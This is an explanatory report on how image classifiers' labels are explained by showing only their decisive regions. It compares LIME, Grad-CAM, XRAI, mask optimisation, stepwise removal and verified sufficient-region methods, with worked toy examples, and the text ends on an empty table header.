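# Explaining an image classifier by showing only the decisive regions: what people can and cannot learn from them

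## What does it mean to explain a label by showing only the decisive regions?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "beagle". For more than a decade the best image classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their labels are often right but come without an explanation. One way to explain a label afterwards is to hide everything in the picture except the parts that did most to produce the label, called the decisive regions, and show a person the resulting cut-out.

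The input to such a network is a grid of numbers. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) described Inception v3, which several studies of explanation have since used as a test case. Keras, a popular software library, distributes a ready-made version, *InceptionV3*, that takes a photograph 299 pixels wide and 299 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 268,203 numbers in all. The output is 1,000 scores, one per label, all between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. A network is not guaranteed to be right eight times in ten when its top score is 0.8, although people tend to read these scores as probabilities.

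The Keras documentation has an example with another network, ResNet50. For a photograph of an elephant, the network outputs 0.83 for "Indian elephant", 0.11 for "tusker" and 0.06 for "African elephant". A user can learn from these scores which label scored highest and by how much, but not whether the ears, the trunk or the surroundings led to that result.

### Why not look inside the network?

Anyone can download Inception v3 with all of its 23.9 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but a person could do little with them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed that a model is transparent in a strict sense if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Szegedy and colleagues report that classifying one image takes 5 billion multiplications and additions. A person doing one per second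 without sleep would need about 158 years, and would still not know why the network chose its label.

Lipton also described a looser test, on which each part of the model should have an intuitive meaning. Deep networks do badly on this test too, because a single unit (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of networks, have made progress on this problem. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a method for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. The method replaces the neurons with "features" that people find easier to interpret, then traces which features feed into which. On ImageNet photographs, the traced features alone accounted for 94 per cent of a standard network's score for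 the label, averaged over tracings of different sizes, compared with 61 per cent when the same procedure used raw neurons.

Even so, this is a tool for specialists. The project involved annotating 6,600 features by hand, and some in the middle layers stood for things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the "interpretability gap" between what networks do and what anyone understands of how they do it may widen as models grow. A user who wants to know why one photograph got one label needs a much smaller explanation.

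The usual substitute is a "post-hoc" explanation, in which a separate procedure produces an account of an answer the network has already given. Lipton points out that people explain themselves in the same way. Someone who says she recognised a friend by his walk has told her listener something useful without describing how her visual cortex works. Post-hoc explanation also leaves the network unchanged, so nobody has to give up an accurate network for a simpler one.

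Such an account can be plausible but wrong. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce misleading ones, deliberately or not. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, Miller (2017) makes a related distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives reasons to think the decision is good, but need not describe how it was made. For example, a teapot's spout justifies the label "teapot", but a cut-out of the spout is a false explanation if the network in fact responded to the tablecloth. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it shows what the network relied on, whether or not people find it sensible.

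### From heatmap to cut-out

A photograph shows a teapot on a kitchen table, with a cup beside it and a window behind, and a network labels it "teapot". Single pixels are too small to mean anything to a viewer, so a program first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are small patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Where the borders fall depends on the program. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) found that the regions selected as relevant varied strongly with how the image was divided.

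Next, an explanation method gives each superpixel a score for its importance to the label. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this by greying out superpixels in many combinations and recording how the network's score for the label changes. The result is a heatmap, which other authors call a saliency map or an attribution map. With invented numbers, and a real photograph's many superpixels reduced to eight, it might look like this:

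| Superpixel | Score for "teapot" | Visible in the cut-out |
|---|---|---|
| Spout | 0.31 | yes |
| Handle | 0.27 | yes |
| Lid | 0.18 | yes |
| Left side of the pot | 0.09 | no |
| Right side of the pot | 0.07 | no |
| Cup | 0.05 | no |
| Tablecloth | 0.01 | no |
| Window | −0.06 | no |

The last step is to choose a threshold, here "the best three", and hide the rest. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) describes this as turning a graded map into a binary mask, in which each spot in the picture is either visible or hidden. The viewer sees a spout, a handle and a lid on an empty background.

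The threshold removes the scores, so the spout and the lid now look equally important, although the spout counted for nearly twice as much. A heatmap with 0.90 for the spout and almost nothing for the handle and lid would have produced exactly the same cut-out. The threshold also removes the four regions with small positive scores, even though together they add up to 0.22, more than the lid's 0.18. The window, which counted against "teapot", is left out too. What the viewer sees also depends on where someone chooses to set the threshold. With "the best five", the viewer would have seen most of a teapot.

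Even before anyone applies a threshold, a heatmap shows only locations, not what the network computes there. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes this limitation of attribution methods in general. One network might respond to the curve of a spout and another to the shine of its glaze, and both would yield the same cut-out.

Each cut-out also explains only one label, so a single photograph can have several. Ribeiro and colleagues used a picture of a dog and a guitar, for which the network's three highest-scoring labels were "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. For each label they kept ten superpixels and greyed out the rest, which gave three different cut-outs. The guitar was acoustic, so the top label was wrong, but its cut-out contained the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand. A viewer who saw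 only this cut-out, without the scores, would not know that the decision was close or that the photograph included a dog.

### The case for leaving things out

Explanations leave out so much partly because showing everything is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model, and they add that nobody can be expected to follow hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even with a weight beside each one. Schuessler and Weiß (2019) give the same reason in *Minimalistic Explanations*, a pilot study of whether people can name an object from its cut-out. They argue that a full account of a complex model is often neither feasible nor understandable, so an explanation has to select what to show.

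The rest of the answer comes from how people explain things to each other. Miller found that they rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and are good at picking one or two causes out of a great many. In a well-known psychological experiment he describes, participants read a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr. Jones who dies in a car accident, then completed a sentence beginning "if only". A later analysis found over 20 events and 30 causes in the story, all relevant to the death. Participants tended to undo Mr. Jones's route home when the story made it unusual, and his early departure from work when the story included that instead.

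This is a good argument for short explanations but a weaker one for cut-outs, because people select the causes that separate what happened from what they expected, not the largest causes. Miller's example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were both necessary for it, but only the seals are a satisfying explanation, since oxygen is present at every launch. Thresholding a heatmap doesn't select regions this way. In the imagined photograph, the handle has the second-highest score, but it doesn't explain why the network didn't answer "coffeepot", since coffeepots have handles too.

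Miller argues that extracting causes and displaying them, as all methods of this kind do, is attribution and does not yet amount to giving an explanation. The viewer still has to work out why those causes produced that result. When the regions in a cut-out make sense, this step is so quick that it is easy to overlook. Anyone can see why a spout suggests a teapot, but that connection comes from the viewer's own knowledge of teapots, and the network may have made a different one.

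### Three questions about one cut-out

Someone looking at a cut-out may want to know what the object is, what label the network gave, or what the network relied on. These questions hardly seem separate for the teapot, because the object is a teapot, the label is "teapot", and the network relied on parts of the teapot.

The object in a photograph, the label a classifier gives it and the part of the photograph the classifier relied on can all differ. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created such a case by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier gave the label "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose. One of these photographs showed a husky in snow, which the classifier labelled "wolf" because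 of the snow.

LIME's explanation for this photograph picks out the snowy background. A person who sees only those patches can't name the animal and would probably not guess "wolf" either, but the patches describe the classifier about as well as a cut-out can. We can say this with some confidence because the experimenters deliberately trained the classifier to rely on snow. If a different method had produced a cut-out of the husky's face, everyone would have recognised a dog and many would have found the explanation sensible, but it would have been false.

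Success on one question is poor evidence about the others, so each needs its own kind of test. Researchers test whether people recognise the object by showing them cut-outs and asking for a name. They test whether a region is enough for the network by covering the rest of the image and checking whether the network still gives the same label. Testing whether people understand the network better is harder, and requires a task in which they predict or judge what the network does. Müller and colleagues observe that most evaluations rely on automated measures of fidelity to the network, which do not assess whether the highlighted areas mean anything to a person. They also warn that a method that makes sense to people may still misinform them about the network.

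The word "anchor" can blur these distinctions. Schuessler and Weiß use it for what this report calls a cut-out, the image reduced to the regions that supported a label. A year earlier, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, had used it for something more demanding, an if-then rule with a stated reliability. As long as certain features are present, the network's answer stays the same in, say, 95 per cent of cases, however the rest of the input varies. For a photograph, the features are superpixels, and the test pastes other pictures over everything else. Such a rule has no heatmap behind it because it assigns no score to individual features, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. The algorithmic cut-outs in the 2019 pilot were made from LIME heatmaps and carry no comparable guarantee that the visible regions would be enough for the network.

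## How are the decisive regions found?

A region matters to a label if changing the region changes the network's score for that label. Nearly every method for finding decisive regions builds on this idea. Some hide whole regions and run the network again, while others calculate the effect of a very small change. They also differ in how they combine these measurements into one selection, so two methods can pick different regions for the same network and photograph.

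To make the differences easier to follow, suppose a photograph has only three regions, A, B and C, and a toy classifier labels it "teapot" if C is visible or if A and B both are. C might be the spout, A the handle and B the lid. The score is 1 if the classifier gives that label and 0 if it doesn't.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs nothing from the network except its scores. It works in three steps:

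1. LIME makes many copies of the photograph with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the network's score for each copy.
2. LIME gives each superpixel a weight, so that the weights of the visible superpixels in a copy add up to roughly the network's score for that copy. Only a fixed number of superpixels, K, may have a weight other than zero.
3. The cut-out shows the superpixels with positive weights.

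Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a photograph x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network's score for the label, and G is a family of models simple enough to show to a person. For images, G contains linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, where z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels are visible in a copy, and w is the list of weights. The term L measures how badly g matches the network:

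L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies, and z is the copy as an image. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes a copy count for less the more it differs from the original photograph. D measures the distance between images, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations. Solving this exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

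The toy photograph has only eight possible maskings, so there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, the best linear model has weights of 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.75 for C:

| Visible regions | Toy classifier's score | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
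| A, B and C | 1 | 1.25 |

If every combination of visible and hidden regions counts equally, a region's weight is the average score when the region is visible minus the average score when it is hidden. For C this is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and for A and B it is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 each.

A one-region cut-out therefore shows only C. C is enough for the label, but a viewer would not learn that A and B together are also enough. A two-region cut-out would not show this either, because it would pair C with A or B. A linear model cannot represent that A matters only alongside B, and its largest error is on the copy that shows only those two regions.

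The weights also depend on σ. If LIME counted only the copies with at most one region hidden, A, B and C would get the same weight, because hiding any one of them does not change the label.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a network is highly non-linear even for images similar to the photograph, and they suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits. They also point out that superpixels cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because no particular region is responsible for the label.

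A photograph divided into 50 superpixels has about a quadrillion possible maskings, so LIME tests only a sample of them. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes. Schuessler and Weiß used LIME with Inception v3 for their pilot study, then printed the selected regions and cut them out by hand to smooth the rough edges, so they partly determined the shapes that participants saw. They also noticed that other networks, such as VGG16, led to different cut-outs.

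A close relative of LIME scores regions by their Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a joint result among the players. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, give the formula for region i among M regions:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. Equivalently, φᵢ is the average rise in the score when region i appears, taken over every order in which the regions can be revealed one at a time. The toy photograph has six orders. Revealing C produces the label in four of them, and A and B each do so in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. They add up to 1, the score of the whole photograph, whereas the LIME weights add up to 1.25. But the ranking is the same, and again you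 can't tell from the three numbers that A and B work only as a pair.

Computing exact Shapley values for real photographs is as impractical as trying every masking. A common approximation, KernelSHAP, samples maskings and fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights the maskings differently. Prabhakaran and colleagues compare KernelSHAP, using 50 superpixels, with their own method, which scores nested shapes instead.

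### Cutting a heatmap at a threshold

Computing gradients is much faster than running a network on thousands of altered copies of an image. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel, or one number inside the network, increased slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every pixel and every internal number.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients to make heatmaps for convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. The later layers of such a network output a stack of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each of many learned patterns is present at each place. Grad-CAM gives the k-th feature map, Aᵏ, a weight by averaging the gradient of the label's score y over all Z positions in the grid:

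αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Regions that count against the label disappear from the heatmap before anyone applies a threshold. The heatmap is also coarse. In the VGG network it has 14 × 14 cells, so enlarging it to the size of the photograph produces soft blobs that don't follow the outlines of objects.

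Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, start with regions that do follow edges. XRAI segments the photograph six times, from finely to coarsely, so that the result does not hang on one way of drawing the borders. This gives it a large pool of overlapping regions. It scores the pixels with an older method called integrated gradients, which starts from a plain image x′, usually black, and gradually fades in the photograph x while adding up the gradients of the score F:

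IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Because the first factor is the difference between a pixel and the starting image, a black pixel always scores zero when the starting image is black. In a photograph of a black beetle, the high scores went to the bright background instead. XRAI therefore does the calculation twice, once from a black image and once from a white one, and combines the results. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that integrated gradients can give a single pixel a score of zero even when the output depends strongly on it, and that totals over larger regions are more reliable.

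XRAI then starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds the region with the highest total score for its area, until the mask covers the whole photograph. The order in which regions are added ranks them by importance, and the user decides how much of the ranking to show. In one photograph of two goldfinches, the highest-ranked 3 per cent of the area shows one bird and the highest-ranked 10 per cent shows both.

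One common way to set the threshold is to keep everything above a fixed percentage of the heatmap's maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15 per cent when they drew boxes around objects with Grad-CAM. This rule gives a small region if the heatmap has one sharp peak and a large one if it is flat. The other common way is to keep a fixed share of the area, as in the goldfinch example. This makes cut-outs easier to compare, but they are all the same size, whether the network relied on one detail or on the whole scene.

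### Searching for the best mask

LIME and thresholded heatmaps score the regions and then select from them, without checking that the network still gives the cut-out the same label. A third approach searches directly for a mask that has the desired effect on the network.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described two versions of this search. In the "deletion game", the aim is to hide as little as possible while making the score collapse. In the "preservation game", the aim is to show as little as possible while keeping the score high. A mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and the search minimises one of two quantities:

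deletion: λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(x masked by m)

preservation: λ‖m‖₁ − f(x masked by m)

The first term in each line measures the hidden or visible area, and λ sets how heavily that area is penalized. The program starts with a mask and uses gradients to improve it, typically in 300 steps.

The two games can have different answers. Showing C is enough to preserve the toy classifier's label, but deleting the label requires hiding C and also A or B. The answers also depend on λ, the penalty per region. If λ is more than 1, the penalty for showing C exceeds the gain from preserving the label, so the best solution to the preservation game is to show nothing.

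A more serious problem is that the search can produce a mask that changes the classifier's output without showing which regions were decisive. Neural networks sometimes react strongly to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, and a program that can adjust every pixel of a mask will find such patterns. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask for a picture of a pole didn't alter the pole but put sharp artificial marks in the sky. They reduced the problem by using a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, penalising jagged shapes and shifting the mask slightly at random during the search.

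This approach has the advantage that anyone can test its result by editing the image. An earlier heatmap method had highlighted the rear bumper in a photograph of a truck. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the network's score for the truck label rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not necessary for that label.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, combined the two games. They wanted a region that was enough for a confident label when shown and that prevented the label when removed, and they minimised a sum of four terms:

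λ₁ × roughness + λ₂ × area − log f(region shown) + λ₃ × f(region removed)^λ₄

A second network, trained on 250,000 images, can produce the mask directly at more than a hundred images per second, without repeating the search for every photograph. At first it learned to ignore the requested label and always mark the most prominent object. Training corrected this by requesting a false label 30 per cent of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. This method is faster, but the mask is now a prediction of what the classifier needs, because it is no longer tested on the classifier for each photograph.

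Both papers from 2017 add together quantities with no common unit, such as area, smoothness and score. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that this makes the result hard to interpret, because different weights on these quantities lead to different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area in advance. For each of six areas, from 5 to 80 per cent of the image, the program looks for the smooth mask with the highest score. The user then takes the smallest area that reaches a required score, which Fong and colleagues set to the score of the unaltered photograph.

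Searching for the best mask at each of six sizes shows the trade-off between the mask's size and the classifier's score. For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the whole image. Blurring the best 20 per cent lowered the score to about that of a completely blurred photograph. In principle, the method also guarantees that no smaller smooth mask would have the same effect, but the guarantee is weaker in practice because the search may miss the best mask and the true minimum size could lie between two of the six tested.

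### Removing regions one at a time

The oldest and simplest method is to keep removing the parts of an image that matter least to the network's answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, tried this on a network that had been taught to label scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", but not the objects in them. They divided each image into segments, removed the one whose loss reduced the score least, and repeated this until the network got the scene wrong. When they used segments that matched labelled objects, the bed remained in 87 per cent of the bedrooms, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96 per cent.

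Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, turned this into a general method for finding "sufficient input subsets", small sets of features that are enough for the decision on their own. The program removes every feature and records the order, then puts features back, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches the required level. It keeps removing features after the label is first lost because the score can dip below that level and then recover. Removing any single feature from the resulting set would lose the decision, though a different, smaller set may exist.

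In the toy photograph, hiding any one region first makes no difference, so the program's first choice is arbitrary. If it hides A, it can hide B next, leaving C. If it hides C, it must keep both A and B, because neither is enough alone. The method of Zhou and colleagues would stop there, so its answer would depend on that first choice. Carter and colleagues have the program hide the set it has found and search the remaining features for another, repeating this until what remains no longer gets the label. This way, the program finds both C alone and A with B, in either order, whereas LIME's weights do not identify these sets.

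The drawback is that the network has to run many times. Ordering 50 superpixels takes 1,275 runs. Carter and colleagues tested small images of handwritten digits, and ordering the 784 pixels in one of these takes about 308,000 runs. Ordering the pixels of one photograph for Inception v3 would take about 4 billion.

### What the user has to supply

LIME and stepwise removal can explain a network that someone else runs, as long as it returns scores. The other methods need access to the network's gradients. All of them require choices that have nothing to do with the photograph:

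| Method | Access needed | Main settings | What replaces hidden pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | scores | superpixels, number of samples, number of regions shown | usually grey |
| Grad-CAM | gradients and an inner layer | choice of layer, threshold | nothing, since it hides no pixels |
| XRAI | gradients | segmentation, area shown | nothing, but it starts from black and white images |
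| Optimised masks | gradients | area or its price, smoothness | blur, noise or a plain colour |
| Stepwise removal | scores | features or regions to remove, required score | average value |

The fill, the material that replaces hidden pixels, affects the cut-out less obviously than the number of regions and the area do, but no fill is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which a network might mistake for grass and so raise its score for animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. Blurring avoids this but removes little from a picture that was already smooth, such as a seashore. Dabkowski and Gal therefore varied the fill at random during training, using blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half. Carter and colleagues found that setting features to zero affected predictions more than setting them to their average, so they used the average.

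The picture shown to people may fill the hidden regions differently from the picture given to the network. Fong and colleagues show the hidden regions in black "for clarity", but the network received blurred versions that still contain colours and rough shapes. A viewer therefore has less information than the network received.

### What do researchers use now?

Many of these methods are still in use. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of dividing images of documents into regions for LIME, whose basic procedure has not changed since 2016. But vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, and methods that depend on a network's internals do not always work on transformers.

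LIME uses only the model's scores, so it needs no adjustment for a transformer. Grad-CAM has to be adapted because a transformer has no convolutional feature maps. The usual workaround is to take the numbers that represent each patch near the end of the network and arrange them in a grid, as if they were feature maps. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested how well this works by running 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with one convolutional network and seven transformers or transformer hybrids. They recorded how often the highest point of the heatmap fell inside a box around the object. For Grad-CAM, this was 98 per cent on the convolutional network and 93 per cent on a standard vision transformer. It was 55 per cent on EfficientViT-B2, lower than the 61 per cent for a point chosen at random. EfficientViT-B2 uses a form of attention,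 the operation by which patches exchange information, that needs less computation.

LIME scored between 80 and 94 per cent on all eight networks. A faithful heatmap of a network that relies on the background should miss the box, so these scores do not make LIME the better guide to what the networks relied on. On the convolutional network, LIME's heatmaps also changed more than those of any other method when the photograph changed slightly. Two further methods use a transformer's attention directly, but Nishankar and colleagues could apply them to only one of the seven newer networks.

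Some recent work avoids separate segmentation programs. *AtomEx* (2026) learns recurring image components from the transformer's own representation of its patches, and awards points for each component that covers enough area. On twenty ImageNet classes, this scorecard reproduced the transformer's decisions with a balanced fidelity of 98.4 per cent, usually with four to six components.

Researchers have also applied optimised masks to transformers. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEAMS, which uses a version of the preservation game. SEAMS again penalises the visible area, which the extremal perturbations of 2019 had avoided, and fills the hidden parts with a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. To compare methods, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10 per cent of the pixels and estimated the rest from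 their surroundings. A standard vision transformer then gave the original label an average probability of 74 per cent with SEAMS, 43 per cent with iGOS++, an earlier mask method, and 24 per cent with extremal perturbations. The full version of SEAMS takes about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

The same experiments confirm on a larger scale what Schuessler and Weiß noticed about VGG16. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search on one network from different random starting points, the masks overlapped by about 60 per cent, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Masks from a transformer and a convolutional network overlapped by only 13 per cent, although they did about equally well in tests of how the score changes as pixels are added or removed. Trędowicz and colleagues also caution that the pixels in a SEAMS mask are sufficient with the fill used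 in the search but might not be with a different fill.

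## When is a region enough for the network, and is there only one such region?

A region is sufficient if the network still gives the photograph the same label when everything else is hidden. Whether a region passes this test depends on what fills the hidden area, how high the label's score must be, and how many different fills are tried. A photograph can also contain several sufficient regions that share no pixels.

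### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

Let N(x) be the network's label for a photograph x, let R be the set of all its regions, and let x[S, b] be the photograph with only the regions in S visible and the fill b everywhere else. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give definitions that come down to this:

- S is sufficient if N(x[S, b]) = N(x). Showing only S keeps the label.
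- S is necessary if N(x[R∖S, b]) ≠ N(x). Hiding only S loses the label.
- A sufficient or necessary set is minimal if no smaller set inside it has the same property.

The toy classifier outputs "teapot" if C is visible or if A and B both are, so its minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A,B}. A minimal set need not be the smallest one. {A,B} is larger than {C}, but it is minimal because neither A nor B is enough alone. The minimal necessary sets are {A,C} and {B,C}.

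You can work out the necessary sets from the sufficient sets, and vice versa. To lose the label, you have to hide at least one region from every sufficient set. If the sufficient sets are {C} and {A,B}, you have to hide C and either A or B, so the necessary sets are {A,C} and {B,C}. Conversely, to keep the label, you have to show at least one region from every necessary set. C is in both, so {C} is sufficient. Without C, you have to show both A and B, which gives {A,B}.

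This reasoning assumes that revealing more of a photograph never changes the label the network already gives it, a property called monotonicity. For monotonic classifiers, Kelly and Chockler prove that every sufficient set of pixels overlaps with every necessary set. Real image classifiers are not monotonic, so a region that is enough alone can stop being enough when a little more of the photograph is visible. In one of their examples, the network ResNet50 labels a whole photograph "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels is sufficient for that label. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph to that set changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

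### Complete explanations

Someone who sees only C cannot tell that the label would survive without it. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stronger notion, the complete explanation, as a set that is both sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller set with both properties. The toy classifier has two, {A,C} and {B,C}, and LIME's two-region cut-out is one of them. Here the complete explanations are the same as the minimal necessary sets, but they aren't always. If a classifier answered "teapot" only when A and B were both visible, hiding either one would lose the label, but the only complete explanation would be {A,B}.

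A region can also keep the same label with a very low score. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a score of 0.6, and a tiny sufficient region got the same label with a score of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a parameter, δ, and require the visible region's score to be at least δ times the original. With this requirement, the complete explanation for the washbasin scored 0.757, more than the whole photograph. When they hid that region, the network labelled the rest of the photograph "toilet seat".

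They also look for a complete explanation with exactly the original score, which they call 1-complete. They call the extra pixels this requires "adjustment pixels". For the washbasin, these pixels lowered the score from 0.757 to 0.6, and the resulting set covered 82 per cent of the image.

The algorithm needs only the network's outputs:

1. ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, ranks the pixels by their estimated influence on the label. It divides the photograph into four random parts, hides them in every combination and records which combinations keep the label. It then subdivides the parts in the successful combinations and repeats the test. By default it does all this from 20 different starting divisions.
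2. The program takes a blank picture and a copy of the photograph. Going down the ranking, it reveals each pixel in the blank picture and hides the same pixel in the copy.
3. It stops when the formerly blank picture has the right label with the required score and the copy has lost the label.
4. To match the original score, it goes on adding pixels. It picks low-ranked ones if the score is too high and high-ranked ones if it is too low.

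The result is only approximately minimal. If the ranking for the toy photograph were A, B, C, the program would reveal all three regions before stopping, although {A,C} would be enough. Finding exact answers is computationally intractable for all of these kinds of explanation. The approximate version took about 6 seconds per photograph on ResNet50 and 16 on a Swin transformer. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of network runs ReX needs grows in proportion to the number of pixels. In the stepwise removal described earlier, it grows with the square of the number of pixels.

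Kelly and Chockler used ReX to find sufficient regions across three networks and three collections of photographs. The regions that reproduced the network's label averaged about 4 per cent of the image, while those that matched its original score averaged about 53 per cent. When they used LIME's ranking instead, the averages were 14 and 54 per cent.

The label a network gives after a complete explanation is hidden can also be informative. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the region around the muzzle changed ResNet50's label to "guenon", another monkey. The region was necessary to get the species right, but the rest of the picture was enough for the network to label it as some kind of monkey.

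### Three standards of proof

Because a region can be sufficient with one fill but not with another, researchers have used three standards, which differ in how many fills the label has to survive:

- One fill: N(x[S, b]) = N(x) for a single chosen b.
- A set probability: Pr(N(x[S, b]) = N(x)) ≥ τ, where b is a random fill and τ is, say, 0.95.
- Every permitted fill: N(x[S, b]) = N(x) for all b in a stated set B.

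The Anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues uses the set probability, with other pictures as the random fills. There are too many pictures to try them all, so the program estimates the probability from a sample.

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested Anchors explanations for 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs by replacing the backgrounds with other images from the same collections. The network's label stayed the same through 10 replacements for 85 of the digits and 72 of the signs, but through 1,000 replacements for only 37 digits and 15 signs. With one background, the network labelled a "keep right" sign "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence. These results do not refute Anchors, because a rule that holds for 95 per cent of replacements should fail about 50 times in 1,000. But a user who is told that the regions are enough may well assume that they always are.

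With a logic-based explanation, also called an abductive explanation, the network's label stays the same for every permitted fill of the hidden pixels. In the original form, the hidden pixels may take any values. VeriX and most later methods for networks allow each hidden pixel to differ from its original value by at most ε. These methods rely on a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that the label holds for every permitted fill or to find a fill that changes it.

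VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those that affect the score least. For each pixel, it uses the verifier to check whether the label could change if this pixel and all those already discarded varied. If not, VeriX discards the pixel. Otherwise, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation, and the verifier supplies an altered image that the network labels differently.

One pass is enough to make the result minimal, because fixing an additional pixel only reduces the number of possible fills, so any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. With a single fill, one pass does not guarantee a minimal result, as the ladybug shows. Checking one region then takes one run of the network, but proving that it is minimal can require checking every smaller set inside it.

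The stricter standard is hard to check. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifying that a label holds for every completion of an image is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in all cases, although verifiers have improved quickly. VeriX took almost 3 minutes on average for a 784-pixel digit and 14 minutes for a small picture of a traffic sign.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduced the computing time by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any region sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the program cannot tell from the small network whether a region is sufficient, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. On traffic signs this cut the average time from six and a half hours to under three. They also tested whether the regions found by faster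 methods were provably sufficient. Anchors regions were sufficient for 25 per cent of digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. For the stepwise removal of Carter and colleagues, the figures were 22, 6 and 0 per cent.

Verifiers often run out of time on larger networks. The usual procedure then keeps every undecided pixel, so the explanation can cover much of the image. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) instead put undecided pixels in a separate group. Each remaining pixel either provably does not matter or has an alteration, found by the verifier, that changes the label. With this grouping and a faster search, they obtained useful results for networks with hundreds of thousands of units, where earlier exact methods had handled tens.

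| Standard | Checking one region | Finding a small region |
|---|---|---|
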